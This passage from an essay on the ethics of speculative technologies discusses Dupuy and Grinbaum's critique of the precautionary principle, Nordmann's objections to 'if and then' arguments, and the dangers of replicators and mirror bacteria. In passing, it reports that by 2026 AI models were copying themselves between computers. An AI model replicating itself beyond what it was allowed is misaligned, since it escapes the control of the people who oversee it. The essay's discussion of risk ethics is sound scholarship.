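Dupuy and Grinbaum also doubt that the usual methods can handle such a danger. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought it irresponsible to assign probabilities when the stakes are so high and wanted people to make sure that the worst case never happens. They are dissatisfied with the precautionary principle too. Under a French law of 1995, scientific uncertainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures, at an acceptable cost, against grave and irreversible damage. Dupuy and Grinbaum ask how anyone could make a measure proportionate to damage of unknown size. The principle also rests on the assumptions that people know what they are uncertain about and that more research will reduce the uncertainty, but research sometimes reveals complications that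 nobody suspected.

They add that cost-benefit analysis fails near a tipping point, where a small change sends a system into a very different state. Replicators have a tipping point at R = 1. Years of harmless escapes at an R of 0.99 would give little warning of what a slight mutation could do. However, the value of this tipping point is known, so researchers who could measure R would know how close they were to it.

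Dupuy and Grinbaum propose "ongoing normative assessment" instead of a fixed principle. They want people to keep revising a picture of the future that is repulsive enough to make them act and credible enough for them to believe, and to treat the catastrophe as inevitable in order to prevent it. This is meant to overcome people's tendency not to believe in a disaster even when they know it is coming, especially if they see no solution.

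Joy's essay attempted such a picture, and Brown and Duguid similarly wrote about prophecies that prevent their own fulfillment. But the method gives little help in choosing between dangers, because Joy could describe a world eaten by replicators and More could describe billions of people dying of diseases that researchers had chosen not to cure.

The method also doesn't guarantee success. Dupuy and Grinbaum cite the head of London's police, who said in 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through but that his job was to make sure it didn't. In July 2005, bombers killed 52 people in London. The city recovered, but humanity could not recover from a replicator that killed everyone.

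### When the "if" disappears

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this way of thinking about remote technologies. His *If and Then* (2007) describes arguments that begin with an "if" about a merely possible technology and end with a consequence that demands attention now, as though the technology were no longer hypothetical.

He had three main complaints:

- Something that breaks no law of nature may still be impossible for people to build.
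- A failure to prove that something is impossible does not make it likely.
- Ethical concern is "a scarce resource," and people who spend it on incredible futures have less left for current problems.

Nordmann mainly criticized debates over human enhancement, in which writers ask who should have a right to immortality before anyone knows how to provide it. He also mentioned the claim that molecular manufacturing will require a new kind of economy. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* extends the criticism to molecular nanotechnology in general. The three complaints apply to any danger people infer from a technology they don't have, and none depends on self-replication.

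Joy's essay fits the pattern. He says that the breakthrough to assemblers "seems quite likely" within 20 years, and later that the Pandora's boxes of all three technologies are "almost open." Nordmann's suspicion has held up well about assemblers, but he is less convincing about artificial intelligence. Bostrom had written that people could not safely assume human-level AI was thousands of years away, and should consider that it might arrive within 50. Nordmann compared this to creationists who demand that biologists prove evolution beyond all doubt. By 2026, AI models were running experiments and copying themselves from one computer to another, so Bostrom was right to ask people to consider the possibility.

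Bostrom's paper on existential risks contains a good reply to Nordmann. A danger can deserve attention before anyone knows whether it is physically possible, because people have to decide on the evidence they have. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere turned out to be groundless, but the physicists could not have known this without checking. Nordmann considers global warming a better model, because people made sure the trend was real before they looked for remedies. That approach works for a danger that grows gradually, but the first clear evidence of a runaway replicator might be its escape.

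This reply justifies investigating a speculative danger, but not a ban. The physicists used a calculation to check whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, which took little attention away from other ethical problems. Relinquishing whole fields of research would be a far greater sacrifice and should require much better evidence.

Armin Grunwald, another German philosopher of technology, defends speculative work on nanotechnology differently. He treats it as exploratory philosophy, which can clarify ideas before anyone has a practical decision to make. Nordmann had already accepted a similar view, that it was fine to use imaginary technologies to think about human nature as long as nobody mistook them for forecasts.

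Nordmann also worried that he might be dismissing reasonable concerns along with idle ones, and suggested a way to tell them apart. He proposed looking at the research being funded now and asking what it assumes and where it is meant to lead. Gray goo does badly on this test, because nobody is known to be trying to build a free-living molecular replicator. Mirror bacteria passed it years before anyone could make them, since chemists were already building mirror proteins and some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had hoped to make the whole organism.
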